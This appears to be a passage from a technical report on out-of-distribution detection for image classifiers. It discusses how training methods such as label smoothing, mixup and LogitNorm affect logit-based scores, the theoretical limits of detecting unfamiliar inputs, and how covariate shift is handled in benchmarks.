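Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the correct class gets $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and each of the others gets $\alpha/K$. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the targets for a cat are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 each for "dog" and "truck". Label smoothing discourages overfitting and often raises accuracy. It can also improve calibration, since networks tend to be overconfident.

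Unlike the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss has a minimum at a finite gap between logits:

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

For ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.1$, this gap is about 9.1, which gives an MSP of 0.90. Once a training picture exceeds this gap, the loss pushes the correct logit back down. This stops the clearest familiar pictures from moving ever further from the rest, and that separation is what makes the MSP useful for detection. No term in the loss reduces the gap for an unfamiliar picture that happens to exceed 9.1.

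Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested the effect of label smoothing on a related task, ranking correct answers above errors. They trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$. Smoothing slightly lowered the overall error rate but made the MSP a worse guide to which answers were wrong. When they required an error rate of at most 1% among accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

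Another test mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP. The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Sketches accepted | Errors among accepted sketches | Errors among accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
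| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

A small vision transformer showed the same pattern, and its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% to 20.0%. Smoothing was therefore most harmful on the pictures that least resembled the training data.

Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient of the loss. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push of $\alpha - \alpha/K$ to the largest logit when the prediction is correct, and a slight upward push of $\alpha/K$ when it is wrong. For ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.1$, these pushes are 0.0999 and 0.0001. Training therefore holds down the largest logit mainly on images the network classifies correctly.

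Label smoothing also makes the maximum logit a worse score. Among predictions with the same MSP, the smoothed networks gave higher maximum logits to wrong answers than to correct ones, whereas networks with ordinary training showed little difference. The energy score, which stays close to the maximum logit, was also much worse after smoothing.

A correction applied after training can recover most of the error-detection performance lost to label smoothing. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their norm, and uses the largest result as the score. The developer chooses the norm's exponent on in-distribution validation data. The correction penalises the unusually large logits of wrong answers. With it, networks trained with label smoothing detected errors almost as well as ordinary networks, for which the correction made little difference.

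None of this directly measures the detection of new classes, which Xia and colleagues leave to future work. The improved recipe in *Open-Set Recognition* included label smoothing and still detected new classes far better than the old recipe, but its other changes may have outweighed any harm from label smoothing.

### Mixup

Mixup also softens the labels, since a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog has targets of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is then lowest when the cat logit is only about 0.4 higher than the dog logit. CutMix does something similar by pasting a patch of one picture into another.

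Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the newer torchvision training recipe compressed the activations and narrowed the range of maximum logits, which increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Scores that rely on the output or on particular patterns of activation degraded most, while scores based on distances or broader statistics of the activations were more stable. The researchers recommend methods like KNN for networks trained this way.

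Blending sometimes improves the MSP. RegMixup trains on blended pictures in addition to the ordinary ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-200, RegMixup raised the near-OOD AUROC of the MSP from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. A developer who used only the MSP to compare networks trained with and without RegMixup would pick the RegMixup network, on which ASH works worse.

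### Normalising the logits during training

A network can reduce the ordinary loss by making its logits larger, without getting any better at telling classes apart. The curled-up cat from the first example has logits of 8, 7.8 and 1, and a loss of 0.60. Multiplying all three by ten lowers the loss to 0.13, although "cat" leads "dog" by the same proportion as before. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss for every picture that the network already classifies correctly, so training keeps inflating them, and unfamiliar inputs can end up with large logits too.

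LogitNorm, a training method from 2022, removes the incentive by dividing the logits by their norm $\lVert z\rVert$ (the square root of the sum of their squares) inside the loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a small fixed number. Without $\tau$, the normalised logits would all lie between −1 and 1, too close together for the softmax to give any class a high probability. Multiplying all the logits by ten no longer changes the loss, so the network can lower it only by changing their proportions. Like label smoothing, this limits how much the network can gain from being more confident, but it never pushes the correct logit back down for being too far above the others.

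The benefit depends on the dataset. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC, as Zhang and colleagues measured them.

| Training data | MSP, ordinary training | LogitNorm | ASH, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 92.3 / 96.7 | 75.3 / 78.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 74.6 / 91.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm beats every post-hoc method in the benchmark. On ImageNet-1K, it does better than the MSP on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones, and ASH beats it on both without retraining. Accuracy does not explain the poor near-OOD result, since the LogitNorm network was slightly more accurate (76.5% against 76.2%).

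Other training methods follow the same pattern. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 76.5% on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods need larger networks or longer training to work at that scale. Their procedure may also have contributed, because when a method had no published ImageNet network, they fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs instead of training from scratch.

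ISH, the training method that accompanies SCALE, improves near-OOD detection on ImageNet beyond SCALE alone. It uses SCALE's scaling factor in the training updates, so that images with the evenly spread activations typical of in-distribution inputs have more influence on the weights.

### More varied training pictures

Data augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and usually keeps the label. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a picture with the original. Unlike mixup, it never combines pictures from different classes, so the target stays at 1. PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns, and StyleAugment changes their artistic style. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

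| Training | MSP | ReAct | ASH | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 / 85.2 | 77.4 / 93.7 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 76.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5 / 86.7 | 79.9 / 93.7 | 82.2 / 96.1 | 77.6% |
| PixMix | 76.9 / 85.6 | 79.1 / 91.6 | 78.9 / 92.2 | 77.4% |
| StyleAugment | 75.8 / 85.7 | 76.7 / 91.9 | 78.2 / 94.9 | 74.7% |

AugMix raises near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points for the MSP and 4.0 for ASH, so combining the training with the score improves detection more than either does alone. On ImageNet-200, the gains are only 0.2 and 0.5 points. PixMix raises accuracy almost as much as AugMix but lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC by 3.6 points, so here too accuracy does not predict how well a particular score will work.

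Zhang and colleagues think augmentation helps because it makes the network rely less on spurious features, such as fine textures that happen to appear with a label in the training pictures. An unfamiliar picture can contain the same texture and trigger a strong response from the network. If training varies the texture while the label stays the same, the network has to rely more on the object. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

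### Pretraining on other images

A developer can also start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images, such as DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Zhang and colleagues kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained only a new output layer on ImageNet, a procedure called a linear probe. Using the MSP and the maximum logit as scores, they compared it with a vision transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet's labelled images. The DINOv2 version detected unfamiliar images better in every near- and far-OOD test and was also more accurate.

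CLIP, tested with only the class names and no training on ImageNet, was much better than the ordinary network at detecting far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Few scores for CLIP existed at the time, so the results are weak evidence of what a score designed for it could achieve.

Larger pretraining collections are also more likely to contain the objects that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. In *Open-Set Recognition*, a vision transformer detected new classes better than its accuracy predicted, but its pretraining data had included pictures of those classes. The same could be true of DINOv2 and CLIP. This overlap is not a drawback for a developer whose unfamiliar inputs are everyday objects, but a benchmark result may not carry over to inputs that no public collection shows, such as a new defect on a production line.

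A separate approach uses extra data to train the network on auxiliary outliers, which are unfamiliar images that it learns to treat as unknown. Wang and colleagues found that this approach nearly solves the small benchmarks but performs poorly on large ones.

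## Why do the scores miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes?

Even with better training, most scores detect near-OOD inputs less well than far-OOD ones. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and ordinary training does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. An unfamiliar input that shares the features of a training class can therefore get much the same logits as a member of that class.

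Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this failure reflects a flaw in the whole approach. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a logit score measures the classifier's confidence in choosing among its own classes. They think a better formula cannot fix this mismatch, because the classifier may never have learned the information the detector needs.

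One example is a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so the network in effect places every picture on a line from "car" to "truck". A dog gets a low MSP only if it falls near the middle. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks and then tested it on dogs. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores had almost the same distribution as for real trucks.

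Two classes and a tiny network are close to a worst case. A network that has to distinguish a thousand classes needs many more features, and some of these will probably respond differently to a new object. But a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had a similar problem. It classified 95% of pictures from these classes correctly, yet its activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance to the nearest class average, separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. This would be expected if scores respond to the absence of familiar features, as Dietterich and Guyer concluded, because a dog has most of the features that distinguish a cat from a truck.

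### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Logit scores use uncertainty about the label as a proxy for unfamiliarity. As a result, they are wrongly low for familiar but ambiguous inputs, like the curled-up cat in the first example, and wrongly high for unfamiliar inputs that resemble one class.

Li and colleagues tested ambiguous inputs using human annotations of how many labels fit each ImageNet picture. Five networks were much less certain about pictures with several valid labels, even though these are as familiar as the rest. The unfamiliar inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K pictures whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. When the familiar inputs were only pictures with several valid labels, the AUROC was about 60%. This subset is deliberately hard, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary performance.

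The opposite error appeared on the "striped" pictures from Textures. All the logit scores performed at about chance level on them, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about ImageNet objects. Some of this failure may come from known objects in Textures, such as the zebra among the striped pictures, which a network can label both confidently and correctly.

In a broader test of 14 networks on three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and over 60% for the other logit scores. The table shows the FPR95 for a ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt V2-L, a large modern convolutional network.

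| Unfamiliar inputs | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, maximum logit | ConvNeXt V2-L, MSP | ConvNeXt V2-L, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| iNaturalist | 70.3% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% | 55.1% | 46.8% |

Switching to the maximum logit improved detection on Textures, whose images look unlike ImageNet's, but slightly worsened it on ImageNet-OOD, which differs from ImageNet mainly in its classes.

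Li and colleagues also found high error rates on text, using BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, the logit scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96%, about the same as a random score. This result is less damaging than it looks because those pairs have the same three possible labels and BART may well label them correctly. On pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, the FPR95 was between 83% and 88%.

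### What the activations leave out

A logit score can use only the information in the activations. To estimate how much that is, Li and colleagues trained a linear detector on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and tested it on new images from the same two sources. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers. Even this detector couldn't clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest network in the paper, a DINOv2 transformer, its AUROC was more than five points below a perfect score.

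The test is good evidence that the two groups overlap heavily, but it doesn't show that the shortfall is irreducible, as they claim. A linear detector can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, and a curved boundary might separate inputs that a flat one cannot.

The ordinary detectors also did worse than the linear one, so the activations contain useful information that these detectors don't use. Much of the Mahalanobis score's problem was that it also counted differences in irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar activations varied most, and kept between 32 and 256 of them, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD dataset. With a small transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse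 on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

### Directions that the last layer ignores

Some information in the activations is lost in the logits. In the first section's example, the activations (3, 0, 2) and the cat weights (2, −1, 1.5) gave a logit of 9. Suppose the only other class is "dog", with weights (−2, 1, 1), so its logit is −4. If the activations change to (4, 2, 2), both logits stay the same, because the cat logit is 8 − 2 + 3 = 9 and the dog logit is −8 + 2 + 2 = −4. Even activations of (103, 200, 2) give 9 and −4.

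The logits stay the same because the change is a multiple of (1, 2, 0), which is at right angles to both weight vectors. In general, if $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) + b = Wh + b$$

No score computed from the logits can detect a change in such a direction, however large. A network with $d$ activations and $K$ classes has at least $d-K$ independent such directions if $d$ is larger than $K$. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes, so changes in at least 1,048 independent directions do not affect its logits. ViT-B/16 has only 768 activations for the same 1,000 classes, so it may have no such directions. If it has none, its logits keep all the information in the activations, and information is lost only when a score reduces the 1,000 logits to one number.

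Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, try to use what the logit scores miss. They split the activation vector into a part along the weight vector $w_c$ of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it:

$$h = h_\parallel + h_\perp, \qquad h_\parallel = \frac{w_c \cdot h}{\lVert w_c\rVert^2}\,w_c$$

The predicted class's own logit, which largely determines the energy score, does not depend on the residual. The logits of the other classes can still depend on it, so their description of the residual as everything the classifier discards isn't quite right.

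The method relies on the finding that the residuals of familiar pictures in the same class tend to point in similar directions.

1. Average the residuals of some training pictures from each class to get that class's typical direction.
2. For a new input, compute the cosine between its residual and the typical direction of its predicted class.
3. Standardise this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and add the two.

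About 13 images per class were enough on ImageNet, and the extra computation is negligible. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the energy score, followed by that of CORE. The last two columns are near-OOD datasets: CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet for networks trained on CIFAR-100, and SSB-hard and NINCO for those trained on ImageNet.

| Network and training data | Mean of eight OOD datasets | CIFAR-10 or SSB-hard | Tiny ImageNet or NINCO |
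|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 77.4 | 80.3 / 79.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 / 80.8 | 78.7 / 76.9 | 77.8 / 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 / 86.7 | 70.3 / 67.6 | 79.5 / 82.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 / 84.3 | 71.5 / 70.1 | 77.8 / 83.5 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 / 90.7 | 79.1 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 90.9 |

CORE raised the average over all five networks from 80.6% to 84.9%, but it did not consistently help with unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes. On CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard, it did worse than the energy score with four of the five networks. Yang and colleagues think that very similar classes have residuals that point in similar directions, so the cosine can't separate them. The SSB-hard figures are hard to interpret because many of the dataset's images show objects from the training classes. On NINCO, which excludes such images, CORE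 gained 3.0 to 6.5 points.

Nearly half of the average gain with the ResNet-50 comes from one dataset, ImageNet-O, where the AUROC rose from 75.0% to 92.9%. That dataset consists of images on which a ResNet-50 made confident errors, the kind a second signal should catch, so the average probably overstates the benefit for more ordinary images.

Ignored directions may not explain the gain with ViT-B/16, because that network may have none. The gain more likely comes from CORE comparing each input with the usual pattern for its predicted class, whereas the energy score measures only the strength of the response.

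### Combined scores, ensembles and larger networks

Li and colleagues argue that none of the usual remedies removes the problem. They tested combining scores by adding the standardised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. CORE has performed better, but its results on CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard fit Li and colleagues' claim that combining scores doesn't solve the underlying problem.

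Li and colleagues' case against ensembles is weaker. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and a detector can treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Bayesian methods are similar but use a probability distribution over a network's weights. Li and colleagues argue that the uncertainty both methods measure comes from limited training data, so it would vanish with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that had fixed features and a Bayesian last layer. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

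This experiment didn't test an ensemble of complete networks. Such networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree about an unfamiliar one, such as a teapot, because the training loss doesn't constrain their answers on unfamiliar inputs. Training on more familiar data may not remove that disagreement. But ensembles aren't guaranteed to work, since all the networks could learn the same features and make the same mistake.

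Adding a class for "anything else" trains a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, but it requires examples of such inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups. Training on auxiliary outliers had a similar limit. It improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits.

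Larger networks with more pretraining reduce the errors. From the ResNet-50 to the largest DINOv2 network, the maximum logit's FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 34.4% on Textures and from 80.4% to 44.8% on ImageNet-OOD. But Li and colleagues found that the errors of the linear detector, which was trained on unfamiliar images, shrank very slowly on ImageNet-OOD as networks grew. In all 12 networks, the best of six ordinary scores performed worse than that detector. Some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than their accuracy predicted, but ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so their pretraining may have included the "unfamiliar" classes.

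### How much the mismatch matters

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity usually goes along with the right one, as it often does for far-OOD inputs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the plain energy score of a Swin-B network reached an AUROC of 95.2% on iNaturalist. How badly the scores fail also varies between tests. Yang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 52.4% for the MSP of a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, while Li and colleagues report 70.3%.

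Even the poor results on ImageNet-OOD are better than chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and as hard to detect as those images. A system that uses the MSP of ConvNeXt V2-L, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, would flag about 30 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch about five unfamiliar ones. The flags could help a person decide which pictures to check, but the system would still accept about 70 unfamiliar inputs.

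In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently measured a similar gap between linear detectors trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and detectors that use only familiar data. The gap was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and between 2 and 10 points in most near-OOD tests. It reached 29 points for a text classifier when the unfamiliar inputs were posts from a Mac hardware newsgroup withheld from training. The detectors that used only familiar data relied on distances rather than logits, so these figures don't apply directly to the scores in this report.

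In one text test, a detector that used only familiar data beat the linear one, with an AUROC of 94.0% against 91.8%. The two detectors used different measurements from the network, but the result is another reason not to treat the linear detector as an upper limit. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier finding that the gap widens as unfamiliar inputs get closer to the training data. The comparison was circular because the original measure of closeness was a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

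### Can any method learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone?

The basic difficulty is that the best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. In a one-dimensional example adapted from one by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same curve centred on 2. The best score is then $-x$, which treats smaller numbers as more familiar and has an AUROC of 92%. If the unfamiliar curve is centred on −2 instead, that score has an AUROC of only 8%, and the best score is $x$.

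The familiar data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose a score. Ranking inputs by how close they are to 0 is a compromise that gives an AUROC of about 86% in either case, but no amount of familiar data will raise this to 92% in both.

Fang, Li and colleagues prove more general results in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call OOD detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can get as close as desired to the best available detector, given enough examples. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if every pair is allowed, except in trivial cases. Overlapping pairs, like the two bell curves, are enough to cause the failure.

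Even when overlap is ruled out, detection remains unlearnable if the available detectors have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of different inputs. Neural networks generally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for the AUROC, so the difficulty affects the ranking as well as the choice of threshold. They also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, and say that these can hold for far-OOD images with clearly different classes and styles. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

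Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They agree that a lack of overlap is not enough, since an unfamiliar input could still be arbitrarily close to a familiar one. But if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable without this minimum distance if the two distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

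These theorems cover any algorithm that learns only from familiar data, and they don't predict how often a given score will fail on real photographs. The minimum distance also has to exist in the space the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in many ways, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave them almost the same activations, so a detector that measures distances between those activations can't rely on a minimum distance.

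## What happens when a familiar object looks different?

A pencil drawing of a cat has no fur or colour, so it lacks some of the features that a network has learned for cats, as a photograph of a fox does. Kang and colleagues found that rotation or noise can also shrink the activations. Covariate shift can therefore lower a score as much as a new object does.

The size of the effect depends on the score. Suppose a drawing of a cat produces activations half as large as those of the clear cat in the first example. Ignoring the biases, this halves all the logits. The fox belongs to no training class but looks a little like both a cat and a dog.

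| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear cat (familiar) | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Drawing of a cat (familiar class, new appearance) | 4.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.55 |
| Fox (new class) | 5, 3.5, 0 | 0.81 | 5 | 5.21 |

The MSP ranks the drawing above the fox because "cat" still scores well above the other classes. The maximum logit and the energy score rank it below the fox because they depend more directly on the size of the logits.

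### Counting altered pictures as familiar

Full-spectrum detection tests whether a detector can flag new objects without flagging altered pictures of known ones. Zhang and colleagues added this test to OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the same OOD datasets but added three sets to the familiar data, which had been 45,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-C supplies 10,000 pictures with corruptions such as blur and noise, at five strengths. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newly collected photographs of the original classes.

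The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for a ResNet-50. The full-spectrum figures are averages of the per-dataset results in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

| Score | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Near-OOD, altered pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 | 47 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 89.6 | 57.5 / 73.9 | 40 |
| Energy score | 75.9 / 89.5 | 56.6 / 73.4 | 39 |
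| ReAct | 77.4 / 93.7 | 59.9 / 82.8 | 44 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 60.5 / 86.7 | 45 |

The last column follows from the other two. Altered pictures make up 50,000 of the 95,000 familiar ones, or 53%, so the full-spectrum AUROC is

$$0.47\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.53\,A_{\text{altered}}$$

For the MSP, $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is 76.0% and the total is 60.8%, so $A_{\text{altered}}$ is about 47%. $A_{\text{altered}}$ is below 50% for all five scores, so a near-OOD picture of a new object scores *higher* than an altered picture of a known one more often than not. The maximum logit and the energy score do worst, as in the invented example. Most of the altered pictures come from ImageNet-R, so these figures apply mainly to artistic renditions.

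Among the detectors that did reasonably well in the standard near-OOD test, MOS dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. MOS is a classifier that sorts its individual classes into broad groups. It requires special training, and it classified ordinary pictures less accurately than the standard network (72.8% against 76.2%).

The best near-OOD AUROC, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix with SHE, a score that compares an input's activations with stored patterns from the training data. AugMix is the augmentation method that also helped in the standard tests. Without it, SHE reached only 61.2%, though its far-OOD AUROC was about 83% either way. AugMix raised the MSP's near-OOD AUROC by only 2.4 points.

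### New objects or a new appearance?

As the DomainNet results for ODIN suggested, a newer score may beat the MSP on the usual datasets by responding to appearance rather than to new objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset to test this. They took their pictures from ImageNet-21K because its makers had collected them in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, and then removed several kinds of doubtful class:

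- the 1,000 familiar classes, along with any broader or narrower categories, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream;
- all living things, because ImageNet's tree of categories handles them inconsistently ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't place cattle under it);
- classes that a network might reasonably treat as familiar at a more general level, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat a cat if it had learned to separate animals from vehicles;
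- classes that people can't reliably tell apart in pictures, such as violin and viola.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a six-hour review. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The familiar data are ordinary ImageNet pictures in the first two columns of results and the ImageNet-R renditions in the third.

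| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Largest cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

ASH beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than the MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats it by even one point. ReAct's poor results may be partly due to its settings, which Yang and colleagues took from the original experiments and did not tune for each network.

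This comparison doesn't prove that the gains on OpenImage-O come from appearance, since OpenImage-O's objects may also be less like ImageNet's. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, which compared groups of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD pictures at similar distances from their nearest ImageNet pictures. They measured these distances with a separate network trained without labels. The energy score and ReAct detected the renditions in ImageNet-R significantly better than the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, while the MSP showed no significant difference.

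A small change to a picture can greatly affect how some scores rank it. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and a ResNet-50 still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the MSP and the energy score both ranked the photograph above 99% of ImageNet-OOD pictures. Afterwards, the MSP ranked it above 95%, but the energy score ranked it above only 84% and ReAct above only 61%. This is a single picture, chosen as an illustration.

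Even on untrained networks with random weights, the detectors tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones, while their detection of ImageNet-OOD images stayed near chance. Some of the response to corruption must therefore come from how a network processes pixels, regardless of what classes it has learned.

### Age, year and brightness

Corruptions and cartoons are abrupt changes, but many real shifts are gradual. In *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained three classifiers and tested each on data in which one natural attribute varied while the possible labels stayed the same. The first learned to predict gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and was tested on faces of people aged 25 down to 1. The second learned to classify book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative and was tested on reviews from 2006 to 2014. The third learned to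 predict a child's gender from hand X-rays, which the researchers made darker or brighter for testing.

The MSP and ODIN detected the changes in age and brightness, but their AUROCs fell below 50% on the later reviews. The Mahalanobis score detected the later reviews and the changes in brightness, but not the changes in age.

Park and colleagues explain this pattern by where the activations moved. Children's faces moved into the space between the two classes, which lowered the confidence but left them close to the training data. Later reviews moved away from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, so the classifier became more confident. X-rays of unusual brightness moved towards the boundary and away from the training data, so all three scores detected them. The MSP detects a covariate shift only if the shift makes the classifier's choice harder. Missing the later reviews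 is a failure if the aim is to notice any change, but not if the classifier still labels them correctly.

*TASTE* (2026) also found that no method was best throughout, in tests that included new classes, corruptions and adversarial images.

### When new objects change too

Full-spectrum tests alter only the familiar pictures, but fog would blur known and unknown vehicles alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* therefore applied 15 corruptions at their highest strength to ImageNet and five OOD datasets. With a RegNet, the MSP's average AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.8%, and the energy score's fell from 85.5% to 76.2%. The energy score did better than the MSP on the corrupted pictures, perhaps because the corruption lowered the logits of both groups. ViM's AUROC fell from 87.6% to 30.3%; it compares activations with those of clean training pictures.

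DART, the method the same paper proposes, adapts to the current conditions. It keeps two average activation vectors, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones.

1. Divide the first batch of inputs into two groups by their MSP, and average the activations of each group.
2. Score each input in the next batch by its relative distance to the two averages.
3. Divide that batch by the new scores, and move both averages towards those of the new groups.

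DART does this at several layers and combines the scores. Its AUROC was 89.1% on the corrupted pictures and 96.1% on clean ones. Unlike the logit scores, it learns from the unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, so it avoids the limits of learning from familiar data alone. But it depends on those inputs having something in common. In the main tests, half of each batch came from a single OOD dataset. When the researchers mixed all five datasets, using a ResNet-50, the AUROC was only 68.1%.

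Training a network to detect new objects can make it worse at recognising familiar objects whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues found that training on auxiliary outliers could significantly reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under covariate shift.

### Should a detector flag a drawing of a dog?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag a familiar object as unknown just because it looks different. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog an unknown object, and a system that abstains on every flagged input can't use whatever ability the classifier has to handle altered pictures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also count such inputs as familiar. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the same rule in tests with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

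Other researchers count the same flags as successes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's answers unreliable. In its tests with a ResNet-50, the energy score separated ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 87.0%, against 80.5% for the MSP. The same sensitivity lowers the energy score's result in the full-spectrum test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats corrupted and restyled pictures as inputs to flag.

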